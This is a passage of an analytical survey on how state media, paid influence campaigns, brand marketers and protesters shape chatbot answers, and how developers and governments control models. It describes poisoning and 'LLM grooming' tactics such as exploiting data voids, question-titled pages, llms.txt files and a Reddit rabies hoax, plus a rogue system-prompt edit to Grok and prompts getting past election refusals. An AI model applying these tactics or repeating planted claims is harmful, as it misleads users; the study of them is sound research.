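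Most of the recent jump came from independent publishers opting out of crawling. The number of pages from these publishers fell several-fold after mid-2024, while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. The result also depends on which year's ratings are used. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year. Under those ratings, Voice of America and other broadcasters funded by the US government are classed as controlled, though they were classed as independent in earlier ratings. With the 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

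State media supply a larger share of pages in languages with little other text online. They account for 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. In Uyghur and Belarusian, nearly 60% of the state media pages come from controlled outlets. But a high share does not always indicate propaganda, since independent broadcasters supply 6.8% of Māori pages and 6.4% of Scottish Gaelic pages.

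In Chinese the figure is only 0.2%, compared with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. Much of the difference probably arises because Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues looked for state wording wherever it appeared. In the second study, only 12% of matches came from known government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%. The datasets and lists of sites differ, so the agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that counting only the outlets' own pages can miss most of the state's text. The shares for Uyghur and Belarusian may be underestimates for the same reason.

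Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence language models most when it publishes a lot, phrases its main ideas consistently and writes in a language that is rare in training data and spoken mostly in one country. Turkmen seems to fit this description better than Chinese, but nobody has yet repeated the Llama 2 experiment in such a language.

### When chatbots look up state media

State media can also affect a model's answers through retrieval. Li and colleagues asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and supplied state media articles with the question. When all the articles came from the country whose language the question was in, the models' answers varied more between languages. The effect was greatest when those articles were in English and aimed at foreign readers. Supplying articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent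 across languages, but the answers agreed less with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the standard of accuracy, though that standard is open to argument for disputed borders.

Those models had to use the articles they were given, but *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) examined which outlets AI systems cite when they search for themselves. It measured news ownership in 77 countries but tested citations in national languages in only 16. When people asked in their own country's language, the systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of all citations to a country's own outlets when the question was in the national language, and 6.0% when it was in English.

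The systems cited state-controlled outlets almost exactly in proportion to their traffic, so these figures do not show that AI systems prefer state media. The ratio of 1.65 arose because the systems cited the matched commercial outlets at only 0.61 times their share of traffic. Paywalls and blocked crawlers might explain that, though the study did not test it. Russia and China account for most of the difference between languages, and a second dataset, based on English questions, showed no preference for state-controlled outlets. Carragher treats the findings about AI as hypotheses for later work to test.

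### Influence without intent

Most of the text in these studies does not count as data poisoning, because officials wrote it to persuade people and its influence on models seems to have been a side effect. Waight and colleagues compare the process to poisoning but say it "does not necessarily require intent", and they believe the influence so far has been unintentional. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article for general readers, the same researchers write that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models, but they expect governments to try in future if they are not trying already.

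An intent to poison training data would be hard to detect from the text alone. A government that decided to influence chatbots could keep publishing the same articles, which would become poisoning only because its purpose had changed. The Pravda network is easier to classify because its sites attract few human readers, which makes it more plausible that the articles are written for machines.

Dropping intent from the definition of poisoning would make it too broad. In a smaller study, Waight and colleagues looked at 41 vaccination schedules from more than 59 countries and found signs that public health agencies influence models in the same way as state media. Few people would call it poisoning when a health ministry publishes its schedule and a chatbot repeats it. "Slant" is a more accurate term for the effect of state media, though this slant differs from ordinary bias in that a single institution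 wrote much of the text and suppressed the replies.

The distinction makes no difference to someone reading the answer, but it matters to developers, because a filter designed to catch attackers is unlikely to reject a real newspaper article or a company web page that repeats an official phrase.

### Official narratives in the West

flyingpenguin's *State media control influences LLMs. Just look at George Washington*, a blog post responding to the *Nature* article, objects that the researchers should have started with the United States. It argues that American schoolbooks, monuments and government histories have long presented a flattering picture of Washington, and that models repeat it while leaving out his pursuit of Ona Judge, a woman who had escaped from slavery in his household. On this view the process is the same as in China, and the researchers noticed it only abroad.

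The objection is right about the process. Waight and colleagues say it applies to any institution large enough to fill the web with its own text, including companies and religious denominations. Li and colleagues found 15.7 million English-language state media pages from American outlets, more than from any other country's, compared with 8.3 million from Russia's. But the post does not measure how often models give the flattering account, and the *Nature* article includes no count of American official text to compare with its Chinese count.

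The best reply is that official narratives in the West compete with published criticism. The post itself cites as evidence a 2015 *New York Times* article, "George Washington, Slave Catcher", which any crawler could have collected if the newspaper allowed it. Chinese censors remove comparable writing about Chinese leaders. The results across countries fit this reply, since models did not favour governments in the national language where the press was free.

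These studies could miss a slant in favor of the United States, because they detect slant by comparing answers in different languages, usually with English as the baseline. English also makes up most of the training data, so a flattering view of American history could shape answers in every language and not show up as a difference between them. The reply also depends on critical journalism reaching the training data, and reputable news sites are increasingly blocking the crawlers that collect that data.

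## Campaigns that write for chatbots

Some publishers now write mainly for machines. They include a network of pro-Kremlin websites, contractors for the Israeli government, marketing agencies and people who object to AI. Nearly all the effects that researchers and journalists have measured came through retrieval, in which a chatbot finds a page in a search and uses it in an answer. Evidence that any of these campaigns has changed a model's weights is much weaker.

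### How a chatbot picks its pages

A publisher can influence an answer through retrieval only if their page ranks well for the search queries the software makes from the user's question and the model then relies on that page.

Market Brew, a company that models search engines, built an imitation AI platform and tested which pages it picked up. The pages that did best cited solid sources, kept to a factual tone and had a tight structure, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026). Alice Lee, an analyst at NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, similarly says in Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* that chatbots favour concrete statistics and strong citations. Real chatbots may behave differently from the imitation, but a misleading page can have all of these features as easily as an honest one.

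A page faces the least competition in a data void, a search query that few other pages match. Golebiewski and boyd described data voids in 2019 as a weakness of search engines, and *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to chatbots that search the web. One of the paper's test questions, "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?", matches plenty of journalism, including articles that debunk the claim. Another, "Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia?", matches little except pro-Kremlin pages.

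Inventing a story also creates a void, because no reliable outlet will have written about an event that did not happen. But few people will ask about the story. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a user will see this kind of disinformation only if the question is very specific, the topic is poorly covered and the chatbot's safeguards fail.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, which some researchers call Portal Kombat, is a Moscow-based group of websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network had about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or roughly 10,000 a day. Alena Radina, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (2025), cites about 182 domains across 74 countries.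 The American Sunlight Project, a research group, coined the term "LLM grooming" for what it believed the network was doing.

The evidence about the network's purpose is indirect. DFRLab considers the network "almost certainly intended" to shape chatbots' answers, and its huge output and small human readership fit that view. People who discuss the network often quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow. NewsGuard reports that in January 2025 he told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". He has also claimed that his own websites had "infected" about 35% of the world's AI. These remarks show that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but they are weak evidence of what Pravda's operators planned. They are also not evidence of success, because Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly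 to justify their budgets, as Alyukov and colleagues point out.

DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda content in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. The chatbots did not mention the network's links to Russia, even when they cited reports that documented those links. The paper also found Wikipedia articles that cited Pravda pages. These citations give the network's claims a second route into training data, although Wikipedia supplies a small share of the text in a modern training set.

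### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. In a test that Alyukov and colleagues published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in October, only 5% of answers supported such claims. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* gives the breakdown of NewsGuard's results.

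| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok) |
| Questions | Full set not published | 13, including 5 from NewsGuard's report |
| Style of question | Obscure and, according to the critics, built to evade safety filters | Plain yes-or-no questions, with a request for sources |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33.5% | 5% |
| Answers that identified it as false | 48.2% | Counted together with inconclusive answers, 95% |
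| Inconclusive answers | 18.2% | |

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for mixing up answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. But NewsGuard's breakdown counts the two separately, so the criticism does not seem to apply to the headline figure. Differences in scoring therefore explain little of the gap.

The choice of claims doesn't fully explain it either. Each question in the second study went to four copies of each chatbot in both Manchester and Bern, which makes 32 answers per question and 416 in all. Only 21 of the 416 supported a false claim. Even if every one of those 21 had been an answer to NewsGuard's five questions, the rate on them would have been

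21 ÷ (5 × 32) ≈ 0.13, or 13%

which is well under half of what NewsGuard found. The wording of the questions probably made a large difference, since a model is more likely to deny a claim when someone asks plainly whether it is true.

The choice of chatbots also mattered. Gemini gave false answers 13.5% of the time, accounting for 14 of the 21 cases. The other three chatbots together gave false answers about 2% of the time. NewsGuard's larger group may have included more systems like Gemini.

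Timing may also have mattered, because Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025, several weeks after NewsGuard published its report. By then, a search about one of the claims could have turned up that report or news coverage of it, so some of the voids may have started to fill. Later that year, Radina informally asked ChatGPT and Copilot two of NewsGuard's questions, whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump and whether President Zelensky had banned Trump's social network. Both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers.

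Both audits asked only about claims that the auditors already knew to be false and Russian in origin, so neither percentage estimates how often ordinary users see Russian propaganda. The second study's 416 answers came from just 13 questions, so a different 13 might have given a noticeably different result.

### Deliberate grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues also found that 34 of the chatbots' answers, or 8%, cited Pravda sites. Nearly all of these came from Copilot, which supplied only a quarter of all answers, so its rate was three to four times the average. The researchers asked the chatbots to list their sources, which most users don't do, so these numbers may be higher than in ordinary use.

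Only four of the 34 answers used a Pravda page to support a false claim. About two-thirds of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with known disinformation. The rest presented the Pravda page as one of a set of conflicting reports, which could make it seem more respectable than it is. Just one of the 30 identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

The researchers argue that the pattern of citations points to data voids rather than successful grooming. If grooming had worked, they reason, Pravda pages would appear in answers to all kinds of questions.

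| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Detailed claims found only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

The pattern is clear, though it depends on only three questions in the first row. The conclusion is less certain, because successful grooming could produce the same pattern. A campaign that publishes millions of pages should have the most effect where nothing else competes with them. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda translates whatever its sources publish, including stories that Western media have covered thoroughly. But a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill some voids without targeting them. The researchers accept that they cannot rule out deliberate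 targeting.

Much of the dispute comes from treating grooming and data voids as rival explanations, when grooming describes what a publisher is trying to do and a data void describes the conditions in which it is likely to work. Lawfare makes a related distinction between deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots and accidental uptake. Its example of accidental uptake is stories from Storm-1516, a Russian operation whose claims pass through so many outlets that they eventually appear in ordinary search results. In both cases, a chatbot repeats a falsehood because little else on the subject is available.

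When NewsGuard published its audit, it also launched a service to protect AI systems from foreign influence operations. This commercial interest doesn't make its figure wrong, but it makes the missing list of prompts a bigger problem.

Neither audit shows whether the false claims had reached any model's weights. A link to a Pravda page is evidence that the chatbot retrieved that page. But 17 of the 21 false answers in the second study did not cite a Pravda page as support. The models could have learned those claims in training, found them on another site or guessed wrong.

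Work published in 2026 has not settled the question. DFRLab found many more Pravda pages in Common Crawl than a year earlier but could not test whether any model had learned from them. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports that in July researchers found chatbots still citing a Russian outlet under European Union sanctions. This is again evidence of retrieval.

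### Israel's contract with Clock Tower X

Israel's government has paid for two campaigns of this kind. Both are unusually well documented because the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who work for foreign governments to file their contracts and published materials with the Justice Department.

The earlier campaign belongs to Clock Tower X, a company owned by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 election campaign. In a contract signed in September 2025, the company promised websites and content to deliver "GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* counted at least 11 sites in spring 2026. Two present themselves as fact-checkers, one on Israeli technology and one on what Americans gain from the alliance with Israel. Parscale confirmed to the newspaper that the sites were meant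 to influence search engines and chatbots. He said they correct false claims made by Iran and pointed out that the company had disclosed everything. Each site carries a notice that Clock Tower X runs it on behalf of the State of Israel.

Most of these sites have only a few hundred visitors a month, according to a Drop Site News report that the Quincy Institute published in part as *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026). The report puts the whole contract at $46.5 million, which covers advertising and placing messages with a conservative media company as well as influencing chatbots.

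Accounts of the campaign's effect conflict. Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas using wording from one of the campaign's sites, and the answer cited none of the sites. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the network either. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using its material, but declined to provide data.

YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026) reports that Drop Site got a different result in July 2026, when it asked the AI search engine Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity's answer was yes, and its top source was allyvia.org, one of Parscale's sites. The answer did not indicate that a foreign government had paid for the page, although a notice in the site's footer did. Disclosure rules written for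 human visitors may do little to inform people who read only a chatbot's summary.

Responsible Statecraft goes further and says that Drop Site found Copilot and Gemini to have been "successfully trained" on the sites, which would mean the material had reached the models' weights. Answers from a chatbot that can search are not enough to establish this without a memorisation test with retrieval switched off, or a similar check. Until there is such a test, there is good evidence only that the material reaches chatbots through retrieval.

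### The Hanover Institute

The second campaign is the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that looks like an American think tank's. It published 124 reports between 6 and 14 August 2026, totalling more than 560,000 words. These counts come from a *Guardian* investigation described in *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026). The newspaper found no sign that the institute exists as a legal entity. The site lists no address and names no researchers.

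The institute's stated purpose is to study what feeds antisemitism in the United States and publish "what the evidence shows". According to The Jerusalem Post, the institute openly says it is government-funded, does not call itself independent or neutral, and asks readers to judge its work by its sources and methods. It says it leaves out researchers' names partly because the subject attracts harassment.

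The money passes from Israel's government advertising agency through Havas Media Germany to Piro, a small New York agency that runs the site. News reports give different figures for the cost. Piro's filing, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026), contains a $900,000 work order from April for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot". More than half was for making videos, and the order mentions neither AI nor Hanover. The Jerusalem Post found a second order from July, worth $100,000, for "accurate, substantiated, and accessible content" about Israel. This order fits the institute's reports much better. The filings do not show whether Israel paid either sum in full or how much went to Hanover.

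Several features suggest that Piro intended the reports for chatbots. Almost every title is a question that someone might type, such as "Is Israel Carrying Out a Genocide in Gaza?" The site has an llms.txt summary for AI systems. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* points out that Piro also sells a service called "AI Story Optimization". The volume is hard to explain otherwise, since few people would read 73 reports published in two days.

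AI probably wrote most of the text. 404 Media tested three reports with a detection program called Pangram, which classified all of them as entirely machine-written, apart from their bibliographies. Responsible Statecraft tested 12 with another program, GPTZero, which flagged 11 as AI-written with high confidence. Such programs make mistakes, but these two gave similar results.

The reports persuade mostly through selection and framing, so a fact-checker could accept many of their sentences and still object to the whole. They cite United Nations agencies, the World Bank and Amnesty International, and some contradict the Israeli government. One calls foreign funding of universities a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents, although Prime Minister Netanyahu has promoted that explanation. But the *Guardian* found that 20 reports answered accusations such as genocide or apartheid by noting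 that no court had issued a final verdict, and that 88 reports cited the same 2022 study of comments on European media outlets' Facebook pages, 454 times in total. Piro's co-founder Daniel Rosenberg told Politico that the aim was to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record and counter misinformation.

Journalists soon checked whether chatbots were using the site. Politico, which first reported on the institute, found that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited the site in answers about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism, according to Calcalist's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza*. The Jerusalem Post found that Perplexity relied on it heavily. *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (Midlane, 2026) reports that Novara Media found no citations in similar tests. The table lists these results alongside those for Clock Tower X's sites.

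| Tester | Campaign | Cited by | Not cited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, April 2026 | Clock Tower X | | ChatGPT |
| Washington Examiner, spring 2026 | Clock Tower X | | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude |
| Drop Site, July 2026 | Clock Tower X | Perplexity | |
| Politico, August 2026 | Hanover | ChatGPT, Perplexity | |
| The Jerusalem Post, August 2026 | Hanover | Perplexity | Claude, Gemini, Grok |
| Novara Media, August 2026 | Hanover | | ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity |

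Perplexity is the chatbot most often found citing the sites, but the tests are too small and too different from one another to rank the systems. Results also vary from day to day. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that Claude's results can change because it depends on outside companies to search the web. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, two copies of Gemini disagreed 17% of the time about whether the same claim was true. A reporter who asks a few questions on one afternoon could easily miss a citation or catch a rare one.

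The wording of the question probably matters too. The Jerusalem Post asked Perplexity, "Is the IDF the most moral army?", which is almost the title of a Hanover report. Many pages discuss the Israeli military, but few have that question as a headline, so a report with a similar title can have little competition in search results even on such a heavily covered subject.

All of these tests looked for citations, which are not the same as influence. Measuring influence would require asking the same questions with the site blocked and unblocked, then comparing the answers. Wullman's Hebrew report, *מכון פיקטיבי ומאות מאמרים* (2026), says that official sources in Israel admit to spending millions on such efforts with results that are far from impressive. Piro was still sending new material to the U.S. Department of Justice in September.

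No one knows whether any model has learned from the reports, and only models trained after August 2026 could have. The first nine days' output totals about 750,000 tokens. That would be around 0.000013% of a training set the size of Olmo 3's, or about one-eightieth of the lowest share at which the experiments described earlier found a shift in company preferences. The amount of planted text may matter more than its share, but the reports would compete with an enormous amount of other writing about Gaza.

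### The trade in brand mentions

Piro sells AI Story Optimization mainly to brands. Other agencies sell similar services as "answer engine optimisation" or "generative engine optimisation". Both names are adapted from search engine optimisation, the older business of getting pages to rank well on Google. Clients of these services want a chatbot to name their product when someone asks what to buy.

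Piro describes its method on its website and in a LinkedIn post by Rosenberg, both of which 404 Media quotes. The agency maps the sources that models draw on, including Reddit threads, YouTube transcripts, review sites and product comparisons, and scores each by how much it affects the models' answers. It then looks for places where a client's story is "thin, inconsistent, or missing", which are in effect data voids, and strengthens the story there.

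Much of this is ordinary marketing. A company that publishes a clear and accurate description of its product helps a chatbot answer correctly. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) that the same activity "might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign", depending on one's perspective. The difference also depends on whether the claims are true and whether readers can tell who paid for them. People reading a chatbot's answer can't easily judge either, especially when the advice is based on a forum post that appears to come from a satisfied customer.

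It is hard to establish how well these services work, because most of the claims come from the companies that sell them. Market Brew based its findings on its own imitation of an AI platform. The laboratory experiments with Citroën and Renault show that planted comparisons can shift a small model's preferences by changing its weights, but there is no good evidence that a real marketing campaign has done so. Even a campaign's effect through retrieval is hard to measure, because a chatbot that recommends a well-known brand might have done so without the campaign.

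A harmless invented fact makes a cleaner test, because if a chatbot repeats something no one had believed or reported before, the planted text must be the source. The best recent example comes from Reddit users who were trying to sabotage AI.

### Protest and the rabies hoax

The Reddit forum r/poison opened in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews. Its stated purpose is to discuss data poisoning and the programs that scrape the web for AI companies. Its members also post invented stories, hoping AI systems will repeat them.

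In June, users coordinated posts claiming that Donald Trump had died of rabies on the 7th. One post claimed that Vice President JD Vance had infected Trump with a bite and had since died at the age of 205. For a time, people who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether the president was dead got an AI summary stating that Trump "died, June 7, 2026, from rabies". The summary appears to have been corrected since.

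Few people would have believed the original post. The summary kept the central claim but dropped the absurd details that marked it as a joke, so the public saw a more convincing version than the author wrote. There was also no news coverage to contradict the hoax, since newspapers had no reason to report that the president did not have rabies.

The summary almost certainly relied on retrieval, since it repeated a claim about a specific recent date and the answer could change without anyone retraining a model. Nothing suggests that the claim entered the model's weights, although AdNews says the model "absorbed" the story. The measured effect is a single false summary, seen by an unknown number of people.

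Other opponents of AI target the training data itself with the tarpits and the Poison Fountain tool described earlier. A little of this material has reached a published training set, but it is unknown whether it has made any model worse. Ford thinks AI companies will put up with some poisoning on Reddit because the site offers so much natural human writing.

The protesters mainly object to scraping. AI companies collect people's writing in bulk, usually without asking or paying, and a single author has little chance of stopping them. Poisoning gives protesters a way to penalize companies whose crawlers ignore robots.txt, or at least to make them check what they collect.

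Whether this counts as civil disobedience depends partly on how strictly one uses the term. It usually means breaking a law openly and nonviolently to change a law or policy. The case for using it here is that the forum is public, nobody uses force, and the participants object to a practice they consider unjust. Tools that target crawlers fit best because they affect only machines that visit the owner's site, and the owner can give notice in advance.

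One argument against calling this civil disobedience is that a protest has to break a rule to count as disobedience, even if the protest is justified. Posting a silly story about a politician is legal in many countries, and Reddit says it has taken no action against the forum because its content is "clearly satire". Most participants are also anonymous, whereas people who practise civil disobedience traditionally accept the risk of punishment to show that they are sincere.

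The more serious objection is that the rabies hoax misled DuckDuckGo's users, who had not scraped anything. A sit-in also inconveniences bystanders, but they can see that a protest is under way and what it is about, which readers of a false summary cannot. The hoax works only if the reader's software repeats the joke as fact, so the public receives misinformation without the protest's message. On balance, "sabotage" or "satire" describes the false posts better than "civil disobedience" does. That term better fits a tarpit on one's own website, though a tarpit could also be called simple self-defence.

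## Control by developers, owners and governments

A company that builds a language model chooses the model's training documents and writes the filter that outsiders would have to get their text past. It also decides how often the model sees each document, trains how the model answers, and can place instructions before every conversation. It can remove text as well, whereas most outsiders can only add it. Governments rarely have this access themselves, but they can make rules for the companies that do.

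### Four ways to change an answer

| Means | Precision | How long it lasts | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and weighting training data | Low for a single opinion | Until later training weakens it or a new model replaces this one | Staff who handle the data, and outsiders if the company publishes it |
| Post-training | Moderate, with side effects on other topics | As long as the company offers that version | Staff, and outsiders who keep repeating the same questions |
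| Standing instructions | Exact in wording, less so in effect | Until someone edits them | Anyone, if the company publishes them |
| Preferred reference sources | Depends on what the sources contain | Until the settings or the sources change | Users who read the citations |

Developers routinely weight training data when building a model. Olmo 3's developers gave science and software a larger share of the training data, but the effect on the model's view of any one subject would have been hard to predict. A developer who wants to instil a particular claim can do so far more precisely by writing documents for that purpose and training the model on them last, as the researchers did in *Believe It or Not*.

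Outsiders can detect the effects of post-training only through a model's answers. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (2025) records how 12 models answered more than 12,000 questions, asked almost daily from July to November 2024, during the US election campaign. Such a record can show when a model's answers changed, but not whether the company altered the weights, the instructions or the search settings.

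The system prompt is text that the developer inserts before the user's message to give the model standing instructions. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it takes effect immediately and stops working when someone deletes it.

Preferred sources can affect a model's answers in ways that surprise even the people who chose them. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI the profiles of invented Japanese voters and asked which party each voter should support, collecting 36,300 observations. Letting a model search X, Elon Musk's social network, made its recommendations in Japan more left-leaning, according to Stanford FSI, a research institute that summarised the study, though many people would expect a shift to the right. The researchers also warn about models that retrieve the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper and classify it as ordinary news media.

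### The change to Grok's instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI runs on X. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast's account asked for a player's statistics, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes.

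xAI said the next day that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke the company's own policies. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI also said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, and it promised extra checks on employees. The company has since posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It had blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident in February too, The Decoder (2025) reports.

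xAI did not name the person responsible, so outsiders have only its word that the change was unauthorised. The incident does show how blunt an instruction can be. Users noticed this one quickly because it spilled into conversations about baseball. An instruction that affected only answers about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

Publishing a system prompt helps only if the running system uses that text and adds nothing to it. In October 2026, researchers who connected to Grok directly found about 1,240 extra tokens of input in every request that they could not read or remove. The extra text may just be technical instructions for using the search tool.

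### Opposite picks for the midterms

Those researchers work at Convovo, a studio that designs and studies conversational AI. They asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and state governor. They told the models to name one candidate without hedging, and asked each question three times. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the counts.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
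|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Picked a Democrat or Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Share of those picks | 97.4% Democratic | 91.7% Republican |

The cause of the slant is unclear. Both models searched the web before answering. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reports that Grok often cited conservative sources, while GPT relied on Wikipedia and on outlets that have content partnerships with OpenAI. When the researchers switched search off and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races and GPT in 43. Because they made both changes at once, the test cannot show how much of the slant came from search. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, argues that a model's choice of search terms already reveals implicit values.

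OpenAI objected that the test used its service for software developers and demanded a recommendation, while the ChatGPT app declined to give one. In Сизов (2026), *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, Parikh replies that simple prompts got past the refusals in both companies' apps and produced mostly matching picks.

Grok's picks fit its owner's politics, but GPT's picks were at least as lopsided in the other direction. A slant of this size is therefore poor evidence of deliberate control.

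### Musk's plan for the training corpus

On 20 June 2025, Musk announced a plan to change what Grok learns, complaining that models trained on "uncorrected data" contain too much garbage (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). Musk said Grok would rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", "adding missing information and deleting errors", and xAI would then retrain the model on the result. He also asked X users to submit "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*.

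These posts announce a plan but are not evidence that xAI carried it out. Other developers also have models rewrite web pages, but usually to clean up the prose. Rewriting pages to correct their claims could make thousands of documents agree with one another, including on any errors, and Krestnikov's small models failed to resist falsehoods that were consistent. If Grok decided what counted as an error, its own mistakes and biases could also pass into the next model's training data.

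### Grokipedia in other companies' chatbots

xAI has published an encyclopedia, Grokipedia, written by Grok as a rival to Wikipedia, which Musk accuses of bias against conservatives. Other companies' chatbots now cite it. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* describes tests by the *Guardian* that found it in ChatGPT's answers. Storyboard18 reports larger counts from Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools. In answers to 13.6 million prompts, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia in about 263,000 and English Wikipedia around 2.9 million times. That puts Grokipedia in roughly 1.9% of answers, with about one citation for every eleven that went to Wikipedia.

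beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia* quotes Jim Yu of the analytics firm BrightEdge as saying that Google's AI Overviews usually show Grokipedia as a supplement to other sources, while ChatGPT often lists it among the first. Most of the questions were uncontroversial requests for definitions and facts, and many were obscure.

A citation count therefore overstates any political influence. Some entries are also nearly identical to Wikipedia's. PolitiFact found that the article on "Monday" was a 96% match but left out Wikipedia's 22 references. Other entries draw on sources that Wikipedia avoids. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta reports that Cornell Tech researchers counted 34 citations of the conspiracy site InfoWars and 42 of Stormfront, a white nationalist forum. These counts are small for an encyclopedia with at least 95,000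 articles, but a chatbot may find only a single bad article on an obscure subject.

xAI has no more control over ChatGPT than any other publisher, and OpenAI could stop using Grokipedia at any time. All of this evidence concerns retrieval and doesn't show that Grokipedia has changed another company's model weights.

### Refusals and omissions in Chinese models

Waight and colleagues found that state media can influence models that a government does not regulate. China also regulates its own developers directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies must use lawful training data and prevent illegal output by screening content and retraining models. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment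 and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, counted 611 services and 306 apps that had registered by November 2025.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a regulatory enforcement campaign that ran from April to July 2025. The regulator reported that the developer BaiChuan had dropped questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. Enforcement therefore affects both the training data and the filters around a finished model.

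Pan and Xu also measured the results by asking nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, individually blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on social media.

| Model | Year tested | Refused when asked in Chinese | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60.2% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | about 36% | about 22% |
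| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% | 8.3% |
| American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0–2.8% | 6–10% |

The difference in refusals is large. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret, because BaiChuan and ChatGLM fall within the range of the American models and the automatic scoring agreed with human judges only 83% of the time. However, a model that refuses most questions gives fewer answers that could be wrong. If the percentages count refusals in the total, as the article's wording suggests, about 21% of the answers BaiChuan gave were completely inaccurate, as were about 34% of DeepSeek's.

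Users can tell from a refusal that something is missing, but some models gave misleading answers with no such sign. One Chinese model, when asked about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. That could be ordinary hallucination caused by a lack of text about Liu in the training data, but the lack may itself result from censorship.

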